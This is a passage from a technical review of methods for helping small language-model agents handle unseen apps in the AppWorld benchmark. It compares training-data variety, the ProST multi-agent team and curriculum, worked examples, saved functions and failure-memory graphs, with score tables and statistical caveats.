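Under the formula, doubling the number of apps raises the ceiling by the same amount as doubling the number of databases or the amount of data in each. If that is right, the agent needs variety in the situations it meets, and new apps are only one way to provide it.

The Test-Challenge scores point the same way. The two middle columns use the same budget of 32,768 tasks.

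| Qwen3.5 model | Untrained | 32 apps, 1,024 requests each | 64 apps, 128 requests each, four databases per request | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.7 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| 9 billion | 26.4 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| 27 billion | 61.5 | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |

The more varied mixture raised the smallest model's score by nearly seven points and barely changed the largest model's. Training on the full dataset, with four passes through its 458,752 tasks, helped far more. That dataset contains the same 64 apps, so the 9-billion-parameter model gained its last 21 points without training on any new apps.

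SynthAPI's full dataset also beat SimSAT's published scores, by 7.6 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 11.6 for the 9-billion-parameter one. The second lead is less certain, because the untrained 9-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on Test-Challenge in Szot and colleagues' tests than in Lee and colleagues'. SimSAT also used its data far more efficiently. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 65.4 with 13,506 SimSAT trajectories, but only 56.2 with 32,768 SynthAPI tasks. SimSAT's models made five passes through their data instead of one, and its teacher sometimes had to combine apps, which SynthAPI's tasks never require. SimSAT's closer copy of AppWorld's interface may explain much of the remaining difference.

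## Using several agents and a training curriculum

In most of the studies so far, a single model planned the task, read the documentation, wrote the code and corrected its own mistakes. A developer can instead divide this work among several agents, each with its own instructions and sometimes its own fine-tuned copy of the model. Usually one agent, the orchestrator, breaks the request into subtasks, and another, the executor, carries them out.

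### Reasons for and against dividing the work

In their survey of multi-agent systems, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a long task needs too many skills for one agent. The instructions for different skills start to conflict, and they compete for space in the agent's context, the text a model can take into account at once.

Small models have particular trouble with long contexts. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes how an 8-billion-parameter model often fails in AppWorld. The model calls an API without reading the specification, gets an error and guesses at the arguments. The failed calls fill the context until the model loses its access token, and it then wastes more turns logging in again. An executor that handles one short subtask at a time should be less likely to fail this way.

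Some evidence suggests that small models benefit from splitting work between several agents. In *Planner Matters!* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that operates software through its screen scored 12.5% as a single agent. With the work split between a planner, an actor and a memory, it scored 27.4% without any training, although each step then took three model calls. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that teams of small agents could beat much larger single models on questions that require tools, even when the larger models had the same tools.

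Teams usually use more computation than single agents, however, which may explain part of their advantage. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both the same number of reasoning tokens, and single agents did as well or better. They explain this with a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. If $C$ is all the text available to one agent, $M$ is a message it writes from that text, and $Y$ is the correct answer, then

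$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The message can't tell the next agent more about the answer than the full text would have. A single agent that used its context perfectly would therefore have nothing to gain from a hand-over. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly, and the 8-billion-parameter model that kept losing its access token did just that.

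Other comparisons between single and multiple agents have mixed results. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) tested several methods on exam questions, with up to 20 times the computation of a single answer. A mixture of models reached 71.4%, while one model that answered repeatedly reached 68.7%. Wang (2026), in *Rethinking Scale*, studied models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that a single agent with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost. Most of this evidence comes from answering questions, where an agent doesn't have to learn how a new application works.

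### What can go missing between agents

*AgentAsk* (2025) sorts 824 annotated errors in hand-overs between agents into four kinds. Corrupted intermediate results made up 37%, missing information 29%, ambiguous references 27%, and requests that didn't suit the receiving agent 7%. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) describes similar failures in simulated office work. Some agents never handed over the next part of the job, and others handed it over before the files or code it depended on existed.

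A developer can use the three categories in *AppSci-Bench* (2026) to find the cause of a failure. The failure is a hand-off loss if the orchestrator had a detail but didn't pass it to the sub-agent, an elicitation gap if the orchestrator never obtained the detail, and an implementation error if the sub-agent received the detail but still got it wrong. Exact names, such as the fields a program must return, are easy to check because a script can search the messages for them.

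An unseen application makes hand-overs harder because the orchestrator has to plan before any agent has read the documentation. In the gift-wrapping task, for example, the orchestrator might plan to wrap the product before adding it to the cart. The executor would get an error explaining Amazon's rule, and would have to report that rule clearly enough for the orchestrator to correct the plan. If it reported only that wrapping had failed, the orchestrator would not learn the rule. A single agent would still have the error message in its context.

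### A team of three small agents

The main AppWorld study of divided work is *ProST* (2025), by researchers at Stony Brook University and Oracle. They also trained the agents with a curriculum, which controls the order in which a model learns different parts of its training data. Their team has three members:

- **The orchestrator** hands out one subtask at a time, with a plan in ordinary language, and reads the executor's report before writing the next. It can create up to 12 subtasks.
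- **The executor** writes and runs the code for each subtask, then reports what it did and which variables hold the results.
- **The critic** steps in when the executor has tried to fix an error and failed. It reviews the trajectory and gives advice in words.

The orchestrator has no information about API names, so its instructions forbid it to mention them. It names the app and tells the executor to find the right APIs in the documentation. This keeps it from inventing API names, but it still has to guess what the app can do.

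The critic's instructions include checking that the executor read each API's specification and fetched every page of results. These checks are useful on an unseen app, but the critic reviews the work only after a persistent error. If the executor stops after reading one page of lamps, no error occurs, so the critic does not review the work.

To produce training data, the researchers had Llama-3.3-70B try 147 tasks at 20 temperature settings, for a total of 2,940 attempts. The tasks came from AppWorld's training and development sets, so Amazon and Gmail remained unseen. Llama succeeded on 1,034 attempts without help. For the rest, the researchers first gave it general instructions, which led to another 1,396 successes. They then gave it pseudocode based on the reference solutions, which added 414.

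Claude 3.7 Sonnet then divided these 2,844 trajectories into subtasks and wrote the orchestrator's messages. It had to leave the original reasoning and code unchanged. The researchers reran the results in AppWorld and kept the 2,708 that worked. The conversion cost about $300. They estimated that generating team trajectories directly with a frontier model would have cost about $24,000.

This data may be poor preparation for unseen apps. Nearly two thirds of the original trajectories come from attempts with hints, and a teacher given the answer has less need to search. Claude also wrote the orchestrator's plans after seeing which steps worked. On Spotify, the trained orchestrator can draw on what it learned in training about what the app allows, but on Amazon it may write an equally confident plan without that knowledge. The researchers didn't test whether either problem affected the scores.

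### How the curriculum works

Each agent trained for five epochs (passes through the data). Standard fine-tuning trains on every step of a trajectory in every epoch. The researchers observed that models trained this way made more errors on the middle subtasks than on the first and last ones. Progressive subtask training (ProST) therefore starts with some of the middle subtasks and adds the others later.

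For one task in epoch $e$, training the orchestrator maximises

$$J_O^{(e)} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[i \in S^{(e)}]\,\ln \pi_\theta\big(s_i \mid I, \{s_j, r_j\}_{j<i}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the orchestrator's message for subtask $i$, $r_j$ is the executor's report on an earlier subtask, $I$ is the instructions, $M$ is the number of subtasks, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the message. The mask $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the subtask belongs to the epoch's set $S^{(e)}$ and 0 otherwise. When the mask is 0, the subtask still appears in the history that the model reads, but the model doesn't learn to write it in that epoch.

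The executor has a second mask, which removes mistakes:

$$J_E^{(e)} = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[A_t]\,\mathbb{1}[s_t \in S^{(e)}]\,\ln \pi_\theta\big(T_t, A_t \mid I, \text{subtask}, \{T_j, A_j, O_j\}_{j<t}\big)$$

$T_t$, $A_t$ and $O_t$ are the reasoning, code and output at turn $t$, $N$ is the number of turns, and $s_t$ is the subtask that turn $t$ belongs to. The new mask $\mathbb{1}[A_t]$ is 1 if the code was correct or fixed an earlier error. The executor therefore learns to write the fix without learning to write the error. The critic's objective has the same form.

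One example in the paper is a request to move the user's wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and disable the other alarms. It has six subtasks, but the paper names only the first, second and last. The labels below for the other three are guesses based on the request, and the schedule follows the paper's rules for tasks with six or more subtasks.

| Subtask | Epoch 0 | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
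|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Log in to the phone app | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| 2. Retrieve all the alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Find the wake-up alarm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Move it 40 minutes earlier | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Disable the other alarms | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Mark the task complete | – | – | – | – | Yes |

The model trains on the second and third subtasks five times and on logging in only once. In total it trains on 17 subtasks, compared with 30 under standard fine-tuning. Leaving the login until the end makes sense in AppWorld because logging in works almost the same way in every app. The researchers acknowledge that this choice may not suit other benchmarks.

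### Scores on familiar and unseen apps

The researchers tested four base models: Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B, and Phi-4, which has 14 billion. Each cell gives the Test-Normal score, then the Test-Challenge score.

| System | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 3.6 / 0.2 | 14.9 / 4.3 | 6.6 / 2.2 | 15.5 / 6.2 |
| Three agents, untrained | 5.9 / 1.7 | 20.2 / 10.1 | 5.9 / 2.2 | 30.9 / 12.2 |
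| One agent, fine-tuned | 24.4 / 8.9 | 34.5 / 16.8 | 26.2 / 8.9 | 32.1 / 14.1 |
| Three agents, fine-tuned | 25.6 / 7.2 | 35.7 / 13.7 | 25.0 / 8.9 | 34.5 / 12.5 |
| Three agents, ProST | 30.4 / 10.5 | 42.3 / 14.1 | 32.7 / 10.8 | 46.4 / 17.8 |

ProST scores highest in every column except Qwen 14B on Test-Challenge. It differs from a single agent in both the number of agents and the training method, so the comparisons below separate the two effects. The effect of using several agents is measured between systems that both had standard fine-tuning. The effect of the curriculum is measured between systems that both had three agents.

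| Change in points | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Phi-4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, Test-Normal | +1.2 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Splitting, Test-Challenge | −1.7 | −3.1 | 0.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Curriculum, Test-Normal | +4.8 | +6.6 | +7.7 | +11.9 | +7.8 |
| Curriculum, Test-Challenge | +3.3 | +0.4 | +1.9 | +5.3 | +2.7 |

Splitting a fine-tuned agent into several agents made almost no difference on familiar apps, where a difference of 1.2 points amounts to two tasks. It helped none of the four models on unseen apps. The losses there are small enough to be due to chance, since the standard error of a difference between scores near 15% is at least about 2.5 points.

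On Test-Challenge, the team's executor also had up to 240 turns, 20 for each of 12 subtasks, whereas the single agent had 50. If a fine-tuned agent needed only extra turns to handle an unseen app, the team should have outperformed the single agent.

Splitting the work among several agents helped some untrained models. Phi-4's score roughly doubled on both test splits, and Qwen 14B's more than doubled on Test-Challenge, but the two smaller models gained little or nothing. The role instructions may give a capable model a way of working that it would otherwise have to learn through fine-tuning. The extra turns may also have helped. A developer who can't fine-tune a model therefore has more reason to try several agents than one who can.

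The curriculum is more promising. All four models improved on both splits. They gained far fewer points on Test-Challenge, but they also started from lower scores there. In log-odds, the average gain was 0.27 on Test-Challenge and 0.35 on Test-Normal, so about three quarters of the benefit carried over to Test-Challenge.

The evidence for the gain on unseen apps is still weak. The largest difference, Phi-4's 5.3 points, is about two standard errors if every task is independent, and about one and a half if results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. Gains in all four models are more convincing than a gain in one, but the models were all trained on the same data and evaluated on the same test. The paper also gives only one score per system, with no repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary.

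The Qwen 14B results show why a developer shouldn't choose between these designs on familiar apps alone. The fine-tuned single agent scored lowest of the three trained designs on Test-Normal and highest on Test-Challenge. Its 2.7-point lead over ProST on Test-Challenge is about one standard error, so it doesn't prove that the single agent is better. But a developer who had looked only at Test-Normal would have seen ProST ahead by nearly eight points and expected it to win on new apps too.

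The researchers didn't train a single agent with the curriculum, though doing so would have taken little extra work. Claude left the original steps unchanged when it divided the trajectories into subtasks, so the same boundaries would fit the single-agent data. If the curriculum helped a single agent as much, a developer could get the benefit without the extra agents.

Training a single agent better appears to matter much more than using several agents or a curriculum. Ma and colleagues reached 46.5 on Test-Challenge with a 4-billion-parameter agent trained by reward, compared with 17.8 for the best ProST team. The base models differ, but Ma and colleagues' agent scored only 10.7 before training.

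### Cost, and where to put the larger model

The ProST team of three 14-billion-parameter models used about 22% less computation per task than an untrained single agent with 32 billion parameters, and it scored 42.3 on Test-Normal, compared with 36.3 for the single agent. Training shortens trajectories, so this comparison doesn't show that using a team reduces computation. In successful attempts, teams processed more tokens than single agents, partly because the agents in a team have to write to each other.

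Each of the three agents also needed its own H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A developer might be able to use less hardware, because the researchers trained each agent with LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. Agents of the same size could therefore in principle share one copy of the base model.

If only one agent can be large, the orchestrator seems the best choice. A ProST team with a 14-billion-parameter orchestrator and two 7-billion-parameter assistants scored 36.9 on Test-Normal. With the sizes swapped, the team scored 32.7 despite having more parameters in total. The difference is only seven tasks, but Żywot and colleagues also found that the orchestrator's ability mattered more than that of the other agents. The *ProST* paper gives no Test-Challenge scores for teams of mixed sizes. On an unseen app, only the executor reads the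 documentation, so a small executor could be a greater handicap there.

### Whether the order of the subtasks matters

To test the order, the researchers trained the Qwen 14B team in four ways. The scores match those for Test-Normal.

| Subtasks in training | Tasks solved | Scenarios fully solved |
|---|---|---|
| All of them in every epoch | 35.7 | 26.8 |
| A random selection in each epoch | 34.5 | 23.2 |
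| All at first, then fewer | 39.9 | 26.8 |
| ProST's order | 42.3 | 26.8 |

ProST's order scored 2.4 points higher than its reverse, a difference of four tasks out of 168. The researchers conclude that the order is substantially better, but the standard error is more than twice the difference. None of the schedules increased the number of scenarios in which the team solved all three tasks.

The gain may come from training more on certain subtasks rather than from the order of training. ProST trains more often on some of the middle subtasks than on logging in or finishing, and the reverse schedule presumably does too. The random schedule, which doesn't favour any subtask, didn't help. It trained on each subtask for 2.6 epochs on average, close to ProST's 2.8 in the alarm example, so the total amount of training can't explain the difference.

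A developer could test this with standard fine-tuning, giving each subtask a fixed weight based on the number of epochs in which ProST includes it. If that worked equally well, the curriculum would be unnecessary.

### Fewer errors, but only on familiar apps

The researchers also counted AppWorld's error messages at each subtask position, using only tasks that the team solved. The ProST team had a lower error rate than the standard team at five of six positions, though the counts are small. At the fourth position, for example, 5 of 53 ProST attempts contained an error, compared with 5 of 24 standard ones.

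These counts don't clearly support the curriculum's premise that the middle subtasks are the hardest. With standard fine-tuning, the error rate was 20% at the first position and 2% at the third. Because the analysis leaves out failed tasks, it may miss the hardest subtasks.

A second analysis used Llama-3.3-70B to sort the problems in each attempt. Problems between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or drifting away from the task, occurred in about 55% of attempts after standard training and 28% after ProST. Failures to check the work adequately fell less, from 39% to 30%. The curriculum seems to have helped the agents work together better, although nobody told them to communicate differently.

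Both analyses appear to use Test-Normal. The solved-task counts in the first analysis match the Test-Normal scores of the team with a small orchestrator, and the latest version of the paper has no breakdown of failures on Test-Challenge. The researchers call their results on unseen apps mixed and suggest that the models may have learned shortcuts or overfitted to the narrow training data.

A developer could test this by giving the orchestrator a new app's API list before it starts planning. If the score rose sharply, the orchestrator's lack of information about the app would be a likely cause. If it didn't, the developer could then check whether the executor reads specifications and whether its reports include what it has learned.

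### Giving one model three roles

McClendon and colleagues tried a cheaper way to divide the work. They used Qwen3-8B without any training and ran it on a single GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The same model acts as the agent and takes on two other roles:

- **The summariser** shortens the history once it passes about 6,000 tokens. It has to copy access tokens and API results exactly.
- **The corrector** reviews the agent's code before it runs. It sees the code, the documentation of the APIs involved and the latest error, but not the earlier history.

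The researchers hid the history from the corrector so that it wouldn't repeat the agent's mistaken reasoning. With the model at full precision and a context of 12,000 tokens, the score on Test-Normal rose from 5.4% to 8.9%. With a compressed version and a longer context, it rose from 3.0% to 5.9%.

These gains amount to six more tasks out of 168 for the full-precision model and five more for the compressed one. The full-precision model's 95% confidence intervals before and after the change, 2.8–9.9% and 5.5–14.2%, overlap widely. All of its gain came from the easiest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, and it solved no tasks at the other two. For the compressed model, the corrector alone raised the score to 4.8%, and the summariser added the rest of the gain.

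Failures caused mainly by wrong arguments fell from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. The researchers suggest that the corrector fixed simple mistakes that had been hiding the model's weakness at planning. GPT-4o assigned each failure to one category, so these counts depend partly on its judgement. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the failures that guided the design came from training tasks or from Test-Normal. If they came from Test-Normal, the scores may be slightly too high.

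Keeping the history from the corrector also meant it couldn't see the real access tokens and user IDs, so it sometimes invented them on long tasks. Passing it a short list of verified values might prevent this, and the researchers suggest something similar.

The corrector could be especially useful on Amazon or Gmail, where the agent is more likely to guess an argument and the documentation contains the right one. McClendon and colleagues didn't run Test-Challenge, citing limited computing power and small models' near-zero scores on it. But Lee and colleagues measured the same untrained model at 7.8% on Test-Challenge, so there may be enough successes to detect a large improvement.

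### Teams that are tuned to one subject

Some methods use a small set of example tasks to search automatically for the best roles for agents and the best connections between them. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tested whether a team tuned this way on one subject works on another. It used two of these methods, AgentDropout and AFlow, with questions about law, crime mysteries, science, mathematics, common sense, and facts spread across several documents.

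Teams using AgentDropout and the model GPT-oss-20B were tuned on one subject and tested on another, in 30 combinations. In 20 of these, the team scored no more than five points below one tuned on the test subject. Some of the other ten did far worse. A team tuned on true-or-false questions about common sense scored 0.6% on legal questions, where the team tuned on legal questions scored 63.5%. The common-sense team had become so specialised that it couldn't give other kinds of answer.

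The roles caused more of the drop in accuracy than the connections did. When So and colleagues kept a team's connections but took its roles from another subject, accuracy fell by an average of 13 points. Swapping only the connections lowered it by about one point. In one failed case, an agent whose role was to extract legal text tried to calculate the efficiency of an engine.

Some teams gave good answers even though their members ignored their roles or each other's messages. The individual models were strong enough to answer without real teamwork, which So and colleagues call "illusory coordination". A team's good score on a new subject is therefore weak evidence that the team's structure transfers. To check, a developer can compare the team with a single copy of the same model given a similar computing budget.

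None of these agents used tools, so the results apply only indirectly to unseen applications. ProST's roles are also less specialised, since Amazon tasks require planning and writing code just as Spotify tasks do. The risk is greater for a team with a music agent and a payments agent, because neither role would fit a shopping app.

### Other curricula

ProST appears to be the only curriculum with published scores on Test-Challenge. Other researchers have tested curricula on other kinds of task, or measured something other than success on unseen apps.

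In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) first train an agent to finish a task from near the end of a successful trajectory. Once it succeeds reliably, they move the starting point back a few steps, and they repeat this until the agent can complete the task from the beginning. In a second stage, the agent also practises from situations it reaches through its own choices.

A backward curriculum worked well in WebShop, a simulated online shop. A model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 80.2% of tasks, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, although the GRPO score came from an earlier paper. But the agent was trained and tested in the same shop. On an unseen app, much of the difficulty comes early, when the agent has to find the right APIs, and a backward curriculum leaves that part until late in training.

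In *MobileForge* (2026), a language model writes practice tasks of increasing difficulty for a particular mobile app, and the agent trains on that app. This may be the practical choice for a developer who knows in advance which app the agent will use. But the agent has already trained on the app when it is tested, so a good score is weak evidence that it would do well on a new app.

*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) addresses exploration more directly, by rewarding its agent for reaching parts of an app that it hasn't seen before. The easy discoveries soon run out, so the agent has to learn longer sequences of actions to earn more reward, which the paper calls a natural curriculum. The tests used mobile apps absent from training, but they measured how much of each app the agent discovered, not whether it could complete a user's request.

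## Helping the agent at run time with examples, memory and better documentation

If a developer can't retrain an agent for a new application, or has trained it and it still does badly, they can change what the model reads while it works, without changing its weights. The model could read solutions to similar tasks, functions from earlier tasks, notes on past mistakes, the results of extra checks, or clearer documentation.

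If an agent reads notes from earlier attempts on a new app, such as Amazon, a better score shows that it has adapted to that app, but not that it can succeed on an app it has never used before (zero-shot transfer). Reading the app's documentation during the task is compatible with zero-shot transfer, since every AppWorld agent can do it. Help that depends on earlier attempts on an app won't be available the first time an agent uses it.

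Most of the studies in this section used off-the-shelf models. An agent already trained to read specifications and check its work may gain less from the same help.

### Worked examples in the prompt

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, tested whether examples chosen for each task would help more than the fixed Spotify demonstration in AppWorld's standard prompt. To collect examples, they had GPT-4o attempt 147 training and development tasks and kept the attempts that passed AppWorld's tests. Each solved task could then serve as an example when GPT-4o retried the unsolved ones. This produced successful attempts at 141 tasks, none of which used Amazon or Gmail.

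The best selection method compares the words of a new request with those of the requests in the collection, then chooses two examples that together cover as much of the new request as possible. If the request is to find songs in a note and add them to a playlist, the two most similar examples might both be playlist tasks, but a pair chosen to cover the request together is more likely to include one that involves notes.

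On Test-Normal, GPT-4o scored 35.1 with no example, 50.6 with the fixed demonstration and 65.8 with two chosen examples. Even a random trajectory from the collection raised the score to 58.9, so part of the benefit came from seeing a real attempt instead of a simplified handwritten one.

On Test-Challenge, replacing the fixed demonstration with two chosen examples raised the score from 33.6 to 38.7. In log-odds, this gain is only about a third of the gain on Test-Normal. It is about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

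The difference may come from an instruction in the prompt that the agent needn't look up a specification that already appears in an example. For a Spotify task, two well-chosen examples may contain most of the specifications the agent needs, but for an Amazon task they contain none of Amazon's. The examples can still show general habits, such as fetching every page of results, and they can help with the familiar apps that many Test-Challenge tasks also use.

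Examples are expensive because the agent sends the whole prompt to the model again at every step. Each extra example trajectory added roughly 100,000 tokens per task, and going from one example to two raised the cost by 40%. Gupta and colleagues therefore tried adding short snippets as well. After each step, software searches the collection for reasoning similar to the agent's latest thought. It adds up to two short matches, each with the code and output that followed, to the end of the prompt and removes them after the next step. Snippets cost very little, but adding them to the two chosen examples did not change the Test-Challenge score, which stayed at 38.2.

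The researchers also tried the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but only on Test-Normal, where chosen examples and snippets together added 14.3 points. A small model fine-tuned on the same training tasks would probably gain less, since it has already learned from them.

A developer could add examples from the new app itself, which would be adaptation. Collecting them automatically with this method requires tasks on that app, each with a reliable test, and a new app rarely has those.

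### Functions saved from earlier tasks

As it works, the library agent that Wang and colleagues trained writes a function for each part of a task, such as logging in to the phone app or finding contacts by their relationship to the user. It saves each function that runs without an error.

Their training method, SAGE (Skill Augmented GRPO for self-Evolution), teaches the model to write functions worth reusing. After the imitation stage, the model attempts two tasks from the same scenario in a row. It starts the first with an empty library and the second with whatever functions it saved. The rewards for the two tasks are

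$$R_1 = r_1 + u\,\mathbb{1}[r_1=1]\,\mathbb{1}[r_2=1], \qquad R_2 = r_2 + u\,\mathbb{1}[r_2=1]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the shares of tests passed by the first and second attempts, and $u$ is 1 if the second attempt uses a function from the first and 0 otherwise. If both attempts pass and the second reuses a function, each earns 2. If the second attempt reuses a function but passes only four tests out of five, the first earns 1 and the second earns 0.8. An attempt that ends without any code loses a point.

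The bonus for reuse had a modest effect. Without it, the agent solved 69.8% of Test-Normal tasks instead of 72.0%, and all three tasks in 55.4% of scenarios instead of 60.7%. Training on chains of three tasks instead of two didn't help.

In one task, the agent had to text the user's parents and siblings who had no Venmo account. It read the documentation for both apps and wrote five functions. In the next task, which asked it to text siblings and roommates, it called the same five functions without opening any documentation.

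On an unseen app, the agent has no saved functions for the first task and has to explore as usual. In the main tests, each scenario had three tasks, and the agent started with an empty library and kept the functions it wrote until the scenario ended. The Qwen2.5-32B agent's score of 50.1 on Test-Challenge therefore combines the third of tasks it attempted without saved functions with the rest, where it could reuse functions it had written for Amazon or Gmail earlier in the same scenario.

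It is unclear how much those functions helped. On Test-Normal, the trained agent scored 71.4 with an empty library and 72.0 with a full one. The full library made the agent more consistent, raising the share of fully solved scenarios from 54.8% to 60.7%, and cut the average number of steps from 16.0 to 12.1. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on Test-Challenge. The library might help more there, because the agent has more to learn about an unseen app. But it might also preserve mistakes, since a function that orders the wrong product without causing an error is still saved. A developer could test whether the library helps on unseen apps by comparing the first task in each scenario with the second and third.

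The main tests also made it easy to find the right function, because the software was given the task groupings. When it had to group tasks by the wording of their requests, the score on Test-Normal stayed at 72.0, since requests within an AppWorld scenario are worded almost identically. When it searched for functions that seemed relevant to the request, the score fell to 66.3, five points lower than with no library. Real users rarely repeat themselves so exactly, so a developer should check that the retrieved functions help before turning the library on.

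### Practising before the first request

An agent that learns only from users' requests makes its early mistakes on real work. In *PREPING* (2026), the agent instead practises on invented tasks in the new environment and builds a memory from them before any user arrives. The study compares this memory with one written from the documentation alone. Practice could reveal rules that the documentation leaves out, but it requires a copy of the app in which mistakes do no harm.

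*Coati* (2026) suggests how much such knowledge can reduce the steps a task takes. Its agent operates a phone through the screen and keeps a manual for each app. In one test on an unfamiliar app, the agent took 22 steps to find a page deep in the menus. With the manual from that run, it took five steps in each of the next two runs, compared with an average of about 34 without a manual. The manual remained useful after an update moved some of the menus. On an app that the model already knew, a manual made no difference. The tests involved only a few runs and no API calls, but the results suggest that memory is most useful when the app is new to the model.

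### A memory of failures

A developer who has no earlier attempts on the new app can still use attempts on other apps. Failed attempts are harder to use, because an agent that reads one may copy the mistake. *Learning from Failures* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents FRESH, a method designed for small and medium-sized models that breaks failed attempts into pieces and records how the pieces are related.

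Suppose an agent has to cancel a flight if the booking is eligible. It looks up the booking and cancels at once, and the system rejects the cancellation because the agent never checked the fare rules. FRESH stores this attempt as a graph, a set of items with labelled links between them:

| Item | Link | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking | verified by | A successful reply |
| Cancel the booking | fails because | Eligibility not verified |
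| Cancel the booking | requires | Check the cancellation policy |
| Eligibility not verified | fixed by | Look up, check, confirm, then cancel |

The graph keeps the lookup as a good step even though the attempt failed, and it marks the early cancellation as something to avoid.

For each new step, a simple search finds items that resemble the current situation, along with the items linked to them. A small neural network then ranks them. It represents each item $v$ as a list of numbers $h_v$ and updates that list using the item's neighbours:

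$$h_v' = \sigma\Big(W_0 h_v + \sum_{r} \frac{1}{|N_r(v)|}\sum_{u \in N_r(v)} W_r h_u\Big)$$

$N_r(v)$ is the set of neighbours with link type $r$, the matrices $W$ are learned, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Each type of link has its own matrix, so the network can treat "fixed by" differently from "fails because". Training pairs a helpful item $v^+$ with a harmful or irrelevant one $v^-$ and minimises

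$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(v^+) - s(v^-))}}$$

where $s$ is the item's score. If the helpful item scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The agent reads the top items as short advice under four headings: what to do, what to avoid, what to check and how to repair an error. Before any call that changes data, a separate check compares the call with the stored conditions and the latest replies. It can let the call through, send it back for revision, block it or hand the task to a person.

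Li and colleagues built the graph from AppWorld's training and development tasks and didn't change it during testing, so the Test-Challenge scores measure zero-shot transfer. The agent was an off-the-shelf Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The table compares FRESH with some alternatives.

| Memory | Test-Normal | Test-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 4.3 |
| The same text about past tasks in every prompt | 25.0 | 8.2 |
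| Search for similar notes | 20.2 | 10.6 |
| ReasoningBank, lessons from successes and failures | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| H-EPM, past episodes and common sequences of tools | 25.0 | 11.5 |
| FRESH | 26.8 | 14.6 |

Having some memory clearly helped on unseen apps. FRESH more than tripled the score and cost about one cent per task, almost the same as running the agent without it. The evidence that the graph itself helped is weaker, because FRESH beat H-EPM by 3.1 points, or 13 tasks, which is a little over one standard error.

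In log-odds, FRESH gained more on Test-Challenge than on Test-Normal, although the graph contains nothing about Amazon or Gmail. General advice may explain this. The published prompt for a Spotify task includes working login code and instructions to read the documentation after an authentication error and check the final state before finishing. The study doesn't compare FRESH with a handwritten list of such advice, which a developer could produce in an afternoon. The low starting score also left many simple mistakes to fix. An agent that already solves half of Test-Challenge would probably gain less.

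The study tested its two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, only on τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. With FRESH, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.5% to 40.0% on airline tasks and from 35.0% to 41.3% on retail tasks. The memory came from other tasks in the same two domains, and the test had only 20 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks, so these results are weak evidence about performance on unseen apps.

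A memory built from other apps can remind the agent to check for conditions before making a change, but it can't contain Amazon's rule about gift wrapping. The graph could include that rule only if it kept growing while the agent used Amazon.

### Keeping a memory useful

An agent's memory can grow too large to use. In ACE (Agentic Context Engineering), an agent writes itself a playbook and adds to it after each task. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran the public version of ACE with GPT-5-mini in *ACCORD*. This version could only add entries, never merge or remove them, so the playbook eventually exceeded the model's context window and the run stopped after 140 of the 417 Test-Challenge tasks.

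Smaller memories can work well. In *CONTRAMEM* (2026), the agent reads at most five short cards, about 1,100 tokens in all, at the start of each task. The average Test-Challenge score across three models was 42.7 without cards, 50.4 with cards based on each model's own trajectories, and 57.4 with cards based on trajectories from three models. The cards encourage habits such as listing every item before making changes. To test whether such habits transfer to a new app, a developer has to base the cards on trajectories that don't include that app.

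The choice of memory method matters less when the prompt already contains worked examples. In *MemSkill* (2026), adding them made the differences between memory methods on AppWorld fairly small.

Memory can also make it harder to run a fair test. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) builds its memory from both the training and development tasks, which leaves none for choosing the best settings. It compares settings directly on Test-Normal, so its best scores are probably a little too high. To allow for this, it also reports the result of giving the agent every guideline, a rule fixed in advance. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (2026) uses a better arrangement, with one set of tasks for growing a playbook, another for testing it before use and a third for the final score.

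### Checking the facts before each change

ACCORD, a method by Jiang and colleagues, makes the agent check its assumptions against the app before it changes anything. The method doesn't store anything from earlier tasks.

They first had Claude Opus 4.6 identify the main cause of each of 30 failed AppWorld attempts by GPT-5-mini. In 11, the agent had acted without getting the information it needed, and in 10 it had received the information but ignored it. In one example from the paper, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist. The cart already contains three other products, and an agent that places the order without looking at the cart buys those too.

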